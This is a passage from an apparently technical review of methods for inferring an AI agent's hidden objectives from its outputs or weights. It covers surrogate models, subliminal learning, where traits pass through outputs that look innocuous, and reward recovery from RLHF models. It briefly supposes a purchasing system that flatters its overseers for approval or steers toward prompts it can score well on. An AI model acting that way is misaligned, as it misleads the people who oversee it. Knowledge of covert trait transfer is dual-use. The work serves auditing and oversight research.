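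These results probably overstate how much of a mechanism is reproduced when a model learns only from another's outputs, because DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with layers copied from GPT-2. In the table, each of the three student heads has the same number within its layer as the matching teacher head. Each layer has 12 heads, so if the student had learned these heads from scratch, all three numbers would match by chance only about one time in 1,700. The heads most likely came from the copied layers. A surrogate of a closed agent can't be initialised this way, because the agent's weights aren't available.

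Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well two models' circuits align. It matches components with similar activations and checks whether they are about equally important to the task. Pairs that performed more similarly did not reliably score higher. On the number task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95, while BERT and DistilBERT scored 0.89 despite performing more similarly. The score can also be high when the student model fails at the task. GPT-2 and its student, DistilGPT-2, scored 0.92 on the recipient task, where the reported figures imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average.

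### Reading goals from weights

A detector can also take a network's weights as input. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

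Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that very different internal states can implement the same goal (multiple realisability), so a probe has no common signature to detect. They also argue that a goal can depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse may learn to look for something yellow in a maze where the yellow thing is cheese. The mouse is in one sense seeking cheese, but nothing inside it represents cheese as opposed to yellow things.

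The experiment doesn't show that the weights lack the information. Anyone could run a network on examples from both tasks and see which it classifies correctly, unless the same boundary solves both. The probes could have failed because different sets of weights can compute the same function. In a linear network with a hidden layer, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the function unchanged. If training is equally likely to produce either version, each weight averages zero for both tasks and a linear probe can't tell the tasks apart. A non-linear probe could in principle multiply the weights along each path through the network, but it would have to learn to do this from at most 1,000 examples. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' inductive bias may explain the failure.

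A reader with more background knowledge can do better. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks trained to play Atari games, with each network printed as 13,586 numbers. Kundu told Claude that the game was from Atari but listed no candidates. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. It was also right in six of eight attempts after Kundu shuffled the hidden units without changing what the networks computed.

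Each network received the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. Claude looked for the bytes with the largest weights. For Pong and Breakout, it matched them to what it remembered about where each game stores values such as the ball's position. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, it noticed that the network was biased towards every action that included "up". For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but didn't remember a layout that fitted them. The inputs and outputs were in the same known order in every network, so Claude could use them as reference points however the hidden units were arranged.

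Claude did much worse when Kundu took networks trained on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that they all had the same shape. It was right in 7 of 20 attempts with one shape and 6 of 20 with another. It mostly named whichever well-known benchmark had the shape it saw. With the second shape, including attempts with shuffled hidden units, all seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs were right, and the other 21 were wrong. Claude did correctly identify all ten untrained networks in the study.

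Naming the game identifies the agent's training task, but not necessarily its goal. "CoinRun" would be the right answer for the weights of a CoinRun agent whether the agent seeks coins or just runs right. Another of Kundu's tests comes closer to what an auditor wants to know. Claude received the weights of two fine-tuned versions of a small language model and had to say which one was sycophantic. It was right in all six attempts, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. In an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had failed a similar test in all four attempts.

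Reading weights could therefore be useful for examining an agent whose weights are available. Findings from a surrogate's weights describe the surrogate, and it remains as uncertain as before whether they also describe the agent.

### Networks fitted to animals' errors

Neuroscientists can fit a network to an animal's behaviour and compare the network with recordings from the animal's brain. In one memory task, a macaque sees two coloured squares, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicates which colour to report. About 10% of the time the macaque reports the colour of the wrong square, which is known as a swap error.

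In earlier recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques, the activity representing the upper and lower colours varied within two perpendicular planes before the cue. During the cue the planes became nearly parallel, and stayed that way until the animal responded.

In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to perform this task with about as many swap errors as the macaques made. The networks' activity showed the same rapid and lasting change. Networks trained only to give the right answer did not fully reproduce this change, and neither did networks trained with the new method but without swap errors to copy.

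This is better evidence than matching outputs, because the networks reproduced a feature of brain activity that wasn't in their training data. It also suggests that a surrogate should copy an agent's mistakes. Many mechanisms produce the right answer, but fewer also produce the agent's errors in the same circumstances. (Similarly, a soft-optimal agent reveals more about its reward than a perfect one.) Removing an agent's errors from the log as noise could discard some of the best evidence of how it works.

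However, the networks did not learn from the macaques' own responses, which were too few to train a network. Radmard and colleagues instead trained them on artificial responses, generated from a statistical model of swap errors whose settings they had chosen by hand. They also used an architecture designed to resemble cortical neurons. The brain recordings came from only two animals. They were already public, so the match is not a prediction of something unknown. The networks do make new predictions, for instance that swap errors are more common when the planes are closer to parallel before the cue.

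A surrogate can match the brain in one respect and still represent a goal differently. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings of mouse neurons that tracked the animal's progress through a task. They argue that a mouse can use such a signal to reach a goal without representing the goal. A surrogate fitted to the mouse's movements might represent the goal explicitly.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to fit one model to human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it in 2024 by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, including in some experiments that differ from those in its training data. Fine-tuning also made its internal representations more similar to human brain activity, although the fine-tuning data contained only behaviour.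 Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that these results don't show that Centaur and people share a mechanism, and they call this inference the ascription fallacy. They point out that Centaur is trained to match human choices, so a good match is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce it. Similarity to brain activity may arise because people and the model respond to the same tasks and descriptions, even if they process them differently.

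They also tested whether fitting was necessary. Five other language models were given information about a two-step decision task but were not fine-tuned on human choices. Some of them predicted people's decisions about as well as Centaur. In a separate analysis, models without such fine-tuning were also highly similar to brain scans.

The behavioural comparison is weak evidence that the models predict equally well, because with only 300 decisions in a single task, even a meaningful difference could fail to reach statistical significance. The brain-scan result is stronger evidence against the idea that fitting choices made Centaur work like a brain, but it does not contradict the original finding that similarity increased with fine-tuning. Training on human-written text may account for most of the similarity, and fitting human choices may add a little more.

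Neither side's evidence settles whether Centaur and people use the same mechanism. Two systems can contain similar information and use it differently, as the attention patterns of language models show. A stronger test would find a representation that Centaur and people appear to share, disrupt it in both, and check whether their choices change in the same way. Such experiments are difficult in people, and an auditor without access to the agent's internals could disrupt only the surrogate.

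Da Pelo and colleagues suggest comparing response times and patterns of errors as well as choices. Most clones learn nothing about timing. If the purchasing system takes longer to decide whenever an order will appear in the monthly report, that delay is a clue that the report affects its decisions, but a clone trained only on the system's orders won't reproduce the delay.

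## What a surrogate contains besides the agent's objective

A detector can be right about a surrogate and still be wrong about the agent, because some of what the surrogate contains came from elsewhere. A surrogate fitted to many agents also contains whatever helps predict the other agents. One built from a pretrained language model also contains what that model learned in pretraining. A language model can also acquire a trait from transcripts that show no visible sign of it, and this happens most readily when the agent and the surrogate share a base model.

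### Knowledge that a weak chess player may lack

Maia-2 is a network that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. It is a population surrogate, with one set of weights for players of all ratings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Ratings are grouped into 11 ranges, and the range changes how the network's attention layers process the board. The same linear output layer then converts the final activations into move probabilities for every range.

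In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2 plays badly at low settings because it represents less about the position. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at a higher one. For each setting, they then trained linear probes to detect 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece.

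The probes were about 96% accurate at every setting, and probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. The high accuracy is not surprising in itself, because all the concepts can be computed from the current board, which the network always receives. The constant accuracy is more informative, because the quality of the moves changed sharply between settings.

Next, the researchers retrained only the network's output layer to choose the best move, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with each concept. The table gives the share of held-out positions in which the network chose the best move.

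| Rating setting | Original network | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%. An output layer retrained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the activations at low settings contained most of the information needed to find the best move.

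Each new output layer learned from positions that involved one concept, which in effect gave it a hint about what matters on the board. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse than the original in every band except the lowest. So the results don't mean that the weak player contains a strong all-round player.

Knowledge that a player lacks can help a surrogate predict that player's moves. Suppose a weak player notices a threat to the queen 30% of the time. Whenever there is such a threat, the best prediction gives the moves that save the queen a total probability of at least 30%. To predict this well, the surrogate has to detect the threat every time, including the 70% of cases in which the player misses it. This is true even if the surrogate is fitted to that player alone. If the same network is also fitted to stronger players, detecting threats helps it predict their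 moves too.

An observer who overlooks this could infer a strange goal. If the player leaves the queen to be captured, the player probably didn't see the threat. But if a probe shows that the surrogate represents the threat, the observer could conclude that the player saw it too and wanted to lose the queen. The observer therefore can't tell from the surrogate's representation of the board whether an odd move reflects an odd goal or a mistaken belief.

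Similarly, a surrogate fitted to both door-seekers and red-seekers needs to represent where the doors and the red objects are, whichever agent it is predicting. Finding the red object's position in its activations is therefore no evidence that the agent being predicted wants that object. A more informative test is to compare the activations for that agent with those for other agents, keeping the maze and the agent's position fixed. Jiao and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ratings.

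### Detectors that read another model's text

A pretrained model can help analyse an agent's output without being fitted to that agent. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used small open-weight models to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that a source document doesn't support. The small model receives the document, the question and an answer that another model wrote. A classifier then uses the small model's activations, especially how much each attention head attends to the document, to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

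The researchers tested seven readers, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, on answers from six models including GPT-4. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one. AUC ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837 across the readers. For the two best readers, it was between 0.814 and 0.849 whichever model had written the answers.

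Some of this agreement comes from features that barely depend on the reader, such as the answer's length and a separate hallucination detector's score. But attention features accounted for more than 88% of the feature importance in one of the underlying classifiers, so these shared features probably don't explain most of the agreement.

Singh and colleagues explain that hallucination depends on how well the answer matches the source, which any competent reader can check, whoever wrote the answer. Because the detector uses only the text, it would give the same result if a person had typed the same answer. The result doesn't show whether the author misread the document, made something up or meant to mislead.

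The method scored higher than ReDeEP, an earlier detector with an AUC of about 0.73 that uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer. But ReDeEP combines only two scores, while the new method uses eighteen kinds of feature, so the comparison doesn't show that the activations of the model that wrote the answer are less informative.

An auditor could use a reader model in the same way to detect approval-seeking in the purchasing system's monthly reports. If people labelled the training reports as flattering or not, the model learns to recognise flattery rather than the author's objective. To identify the objective, it must be trained on reports from systems whose objectives are known, about the same purchases and in the same format. Even then, it would classify two identical reports the same way if one came from a system seeking approval and the other from a system seeking low prices.

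### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model's outputs can pass on a trait that no reader can see in them, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it answered "owl" far more often when asked for its favourite animal.

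Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment using Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built from the same model and trained on these answers became better at counting letters, but remained far behind the teacher.

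The student is in effect a surrogate for the teacher. In the cat experiment, an observer who probed the student and found a love of cats would be right to infer that the teacher has it too, even though the transcripts contain only numbers.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out in a simple form. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and $\Delta\theta$ the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs in the training data with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. If $\Delta\theta$ is small, it changes these outputs by about $J\,\Delta\theta$. The student's first step towards matching them is then proportional to $J^\top J\,\Delta\theta$. Its inner product with the teacher's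 change is

$$\Delta\theta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta\theta = \lVert J\,\Delta\theta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs. The argument does not require the outputs to be about the trait.

In a simple example, the teacher and student start as copies of a model with two weights, both set to 0. The model's number output is $w_1 + w_2$ and its liking for owls is $w_1$. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to (1, 0), which also raises its number output to 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's number output, which depends equally on both weights, so its weights move to (0.5, 0.5). Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's liking for owls were instead $w_1 - w_2$, the same training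 would leave it at 0. Networks that start from different random weights differ in a similar way, because changes that produce the same numbers can have different side effects in each network.

The argument covers only a first small step of training. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.28% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

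On 78% of steps, the student's updates had a small component in the direction of better digit recognition. Removing that component reduced accuracy to 10.14%, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well as before. Two surrogates can therefore fit the same data equally well even though only one has acquired the trait.

A student that shares its teacher's starting weights does not always pick up the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens once the teacher has moved too far from those weights. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals while still recognising digits, then trained students to match only the teachers' digit outputs on images of digits. A narrow, fully connected student made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher, and convolutional students almost never made it. Similarly, a log that covers only one kind of decision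 may reveal little about a trait that affects another kind.

### The dispute over shared initialisation

The gradient argument shows that a shared start can be sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The belief that it is necessary comes mainly from experiments. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between different base models. In a digit experiment like the one above, Li and colleagues found that student models reached 75.16% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% with different ones. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for its control.

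Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal consists of accidental connections between animals and numbers that are specific to one set of weights. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before the experiment, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. The noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the preference.

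Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a compatible account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction given to the teacher acts largely like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Such vectors don't carry over well between models. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had produced with that trait.

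The strongest evidence against necessity comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used families of small language models that differ in known ways, and trained students with many settings. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
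|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row shows more successes than expected by chance, so shared initialisation is not strictly necessary. But transfer between different models was usually weak, and the strongest cases often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

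Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But these probabilities include those for animal names, and when the researchers excluded the names, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. An auditor who has only a log of outputs can't see the probabilities.

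The two sides' results are consistent with each other if a small part of the signal is common to many models and the rest is specific to one model. In practice, an observer can expect strong transfer from numbers only when the surrogate and the agent share a base model.

### What a related surrogate can reveal

If the purchasing system was built on a known open model, the auditor should start the surrogate from that model. The surrogate might then acquire a trait that neither a person nor an unrelated model could find in the log. (The data-processing inequality still holds, since the information was already in the log.)

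Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show how to extract it without training a student. They look for the instruction $s$ under which the base model best predicts the recorded outputs. If the true instruction was $s^*$, the expected loss is a constant plus the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

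over the queries $x$. This is zero when $s = s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive for every other instruction, so unlimited data would identify the instruction exactly.

With 10,000 number sequences per teacher, a new search method recovered instructions that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight other methods, one succeeded seven times and the rest never did. The new method sometimes worked even on data from which students acquired no preference, so students' failure to acquire a trait doesn't mean the data lack it.

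A positive result can still mislead about what the agent wants, because a surrogate can acquire the agent's preoccupation with a topic without acquiring its attitude to that topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model, so they had mostly acquired the topic. The attitude transferred better for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it. If a surrogate of the purchasing system is preoccupied with the monthly report, the system could therefore be seeking the approval of the report's readers, or it could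 have been told to ignore them.

The surrogate may also pick up a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much training on a teacher's outputs raised the log-probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, training on the outputs of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's preferred answer gained most in the remaining 25% of cases, well above the 3% expected by chance, so the answer that gains most is informative but imprecise evidence of the teacher's trait.

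A trait found in the surrogate may not come from the agent. A surrogate trained to predict the whole log, including messages from suppliers, could acquire traits of whatever models wrote those messages. Training it only on the purchasing system's own outputs reduces this risk. The auditor should also train a control surrogate from the same base model on the log of a similar system that lacks the suspected trait.

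### What a null result is worth

Even a closely related surrogate can fail to acquire the trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained by adjusting all its weights named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small, restricted correction to the weights. With 500,000 sequences, adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

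How the observer questions the surrogate matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. (Later experiments by Feng and colleagues contradict the claim in the paper's title.) Feng and colleagues also report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

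Tang and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia model they tested passed its preference for bears to larger ones but acquired little from them. Using a different model as the surrogate could therefore change a null result to a positive one.

The value of a null result depends on how often the method finds a trait that is present. Suppose the auditor initially gives the trait a 50% probability and false alarms are negligible. At the rates in Tang and colleagues' table, a null result from a surrogate with the same base model as the agent lowers that probability to 3%. A null result from a surrogate with a different architecture lowers it only to 46%.

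## Inferring the objectives of language models from their outputs

Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to get high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. To keep the model from producing odd text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, called the reference model. An observer who also has the reference model can see what training changed, as well as how the finished model behaves.

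### The log-ratio formula

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

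Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that this policy is the best one, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. If training reached that optimum, the reward is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x), \qquad c(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$$

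*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula is close to the earlier one for soft-optimal agents, with the whole answer as a single action and $c(x)$ in place of the unknown value of the state.

Suppose someone asks the purchasing system for its monthly report, and it can write a plain report or a flattering one. Let $\beta = 0.5$.

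| | Plain report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after training | 50% | 50% |
| $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | −0.24 | 0.46 |

The reward for flattery was 0.69 higher than the reward for plainness. An observer who looked only at the trained model would see no preference between the two.

The observer cannot recover the level of the rewards. Rewards of 0 and 0.69 produce this policy, and so do rewards of 10 and 10.69. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The observer can still compare reward differences across prompts. If choosing the cheaper of two suppliers earned only 0.1 more than choosing the more expensive one, flattery affected the reward more than price did. But the observer can't tell whether the best report earned more than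 the best order.

We cannot tell from a model trained on single answers whether the system prefers prompts on which it can score highly. This gap is harmless while other people choose the prompts, but it matters if the system can influence what it is asked next, because it might then steer towards those prompts.

The reward for an answer is also hard to divide among its parts. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats each token as a separate action and shows that the token's log-probability equals its reward plus a shaping term. The shaping terms cancel when summed over the whole answer, so an observer may learn that the flattering report received a higher reward without learning which sentence was responsible.

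### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula needs the right reference model. If the auditor used one that wrote each kind of report half the time, both log-ratios would be zero and the preference for flattery would disappear. (An unknown $\beta$ is less serious, since it changes only the scale.)

The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If the developers stopped training when the system was flattering 35% of the time, the observer would calculate a difference of 0.38 instead of 0.69. The error can vary between answers, because training rewards only the answers that the model tries. The log-ratio of an answer it never tried reflects side effects of other updates. The formula also returns a number for any two models, even if neither was trained on a reward.

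Log-ratios can depend heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same six language models. One used the log-ratio as its reward, and the other applied a linear layer to the model's internal representation of the answer. The log-ratio version was usually worse at ranking answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, although it did as well or better on mathematics and code. According to their analysis, it was worse because raising the log-ratio of one answer does not necessarily raise that of another answer with the same meaning but different words. The auditor might therefore find a reward for particular flattering phrases and miss flattery that is worded differently.

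A model may also be very unlikely to give an answer with a high log-ratio, because training can multiply an answer's probability many times and still leave it tiny. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the log-ratio was higher for a correct route than for an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the models never generated a correct route.

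### Learning a reward from samples

An auditor of a closed model usually has its answers but not their probabilities. Samples are enough in principle if the auditor can also sample from the reference model. Take one answer from each model to the same prompt and shuffle them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the trained model's answer is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

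where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The unknown $c(x)$ has cancelled. A classifier that learns to tell the two models' answers apart therefore learns the differences in reward, and the surrogate is that classifier's scoring function.

When one purchasing report in a pair is flattering and the other is plain, the flattering one comes from the trained model 80% of the time. But half of all pairs contain two reports of the same kind, so even choosing by the true reward would identify the trained model's report only 65% of the time. Accuracy on such pairs depends on how much training changed the model as well as on how good the recovered reward is.

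Researchers have judged recovered rewards by comparing them with a known training reward, by using them to classify answers, and by training another model on them. A recovered reward can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Recovering a reward for avoiding toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear layer on the original model's internal representation to score non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one, with an extra penalty for ranking a toxic output higher.

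The rewards recovered for the smaller model correctly classified 84.2% of held-out online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and those for the larger model 88.5%. This shows that the rewards captured toxicity, but the researchers had already chosen the examples by toxicity, which an auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't have done.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

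| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had barely changed its behaviour.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the 60 versions classified comments about equally well but assigned different rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this a strength, because the versions could reflect the variety of human preferences. But all the versions came from one training run on the same data, so their variety shows that the data did not determine a single reward and is not evidence of differences between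 people.

#### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of this uncertainty. Their reward is $R_\theta(y) = \theta^\top \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is the average of a language model's internal representations of the answer's tokens. They begin with a broad Gaussian distribution over the weights $\theta$ and update it on pairs of answers from a detoxified model and its untrained counterpart, using the formula for $\sigma$ above with a fixed scale. They add the data in five rounds, starting each round with the distribution from the previous one.

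They measure the remaining uncertainty by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the set of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 when they fitted the reward in a single round and −897 when they used five rounds. The accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

The drop of 701 in the log-determinant means that the variance of a typical weight fell by only about 29%, because the log-determinant adds up contributions from all the weights and this model's representations have 2,048 dimensions. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution whether the data arrived in one batch or five, so the gap must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use to make the calculation feasible.

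A shrinking distribution also isn't evidence that the method is approaching the right reward, because the distribution covers only linear functions of $\phi(y)$ and would shrink even if the true reward were not one of them. The modelled reward also doesn't depend on the prompt, so the method assumes away $c(x)$. This is reasonable for a toxicity classifier that sees only the answer, but less so for helpfulness, since the same answer can be helpful for one question and useless for another. In a test on helpfulness, the method ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly with Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B.

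Retraining gave clearer evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original reward. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected outputs from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for a toxicity classifier.

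#### A better classifier that is further from the true reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give more weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. One version identifies these "failures" from the reward's scores alone, and another also uses toxicity labels. They tested both versions with two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods, maximum margin and maximum entropy, on 20,000 pairs per model.

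They compared each recovered reward with the training reward by STARC distance, which removes differences of scale and offset and then measures how far apart the scores are, from 0 (identical) to 2 (exact opposites). These are the results for Pythia-410M:

| How the method treats failures | AUC, maximum margin | Distance, maximum margin | AUC, maximum entropy | Distance, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
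| Same weight as other pairs | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight, found from the reward's scores | 0.898 | 0.850 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight, found with toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The best classifier, with an AUC of 0.922, was further from the training reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the training reward, but in their figures the closest version used labels for the property that the training reward measured. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have those labels.

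Patel and colleagues also prove that adding constraints from failures leaves fewer possible rewards. Any constraint that rules something out does this, and the table shows that the remaining rewards can be worse. In a retraining test on another small model, their method reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the original reward. The recovered reward was therefore useful for training, but this doesn't establish that it resembled the original.

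### Taking a recovered reward apart

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model. Their surrogate, a network of 98 million parameters, learns to pick out the trained model's answer. They fitted it to 50,000 contrasting pairs of answers, using versions of Llama-2-7B trained on five known reward models.

The recovered rewards agreed with the originals on 84% to 88% of pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If the correlation compares answers to different prompts, it therefore also depends on the network's inductive bias and on how much those constants vary.

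They then trained new models on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original trained models. An exact copy would win half the time. The new models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons. In another test, the researchers compared ways of copying a trained model:

| Method | Win rate against the trained model |
|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 18.2% |
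| Supervised training on the trained model's answers | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation, with the trained model's answers preferred | 49.6% |

The two methods that also used the reference model's answers did much better than supervised training, which resembles ordinary behavioural cloning. An observer who can sample from both models should therefore consider fitting the surrogate to the differences between their answers. Recovering an explicit reward did not improve the copy, but it gave the researchers something they could analyse.

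They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last layer is linear, so its output also becomes a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

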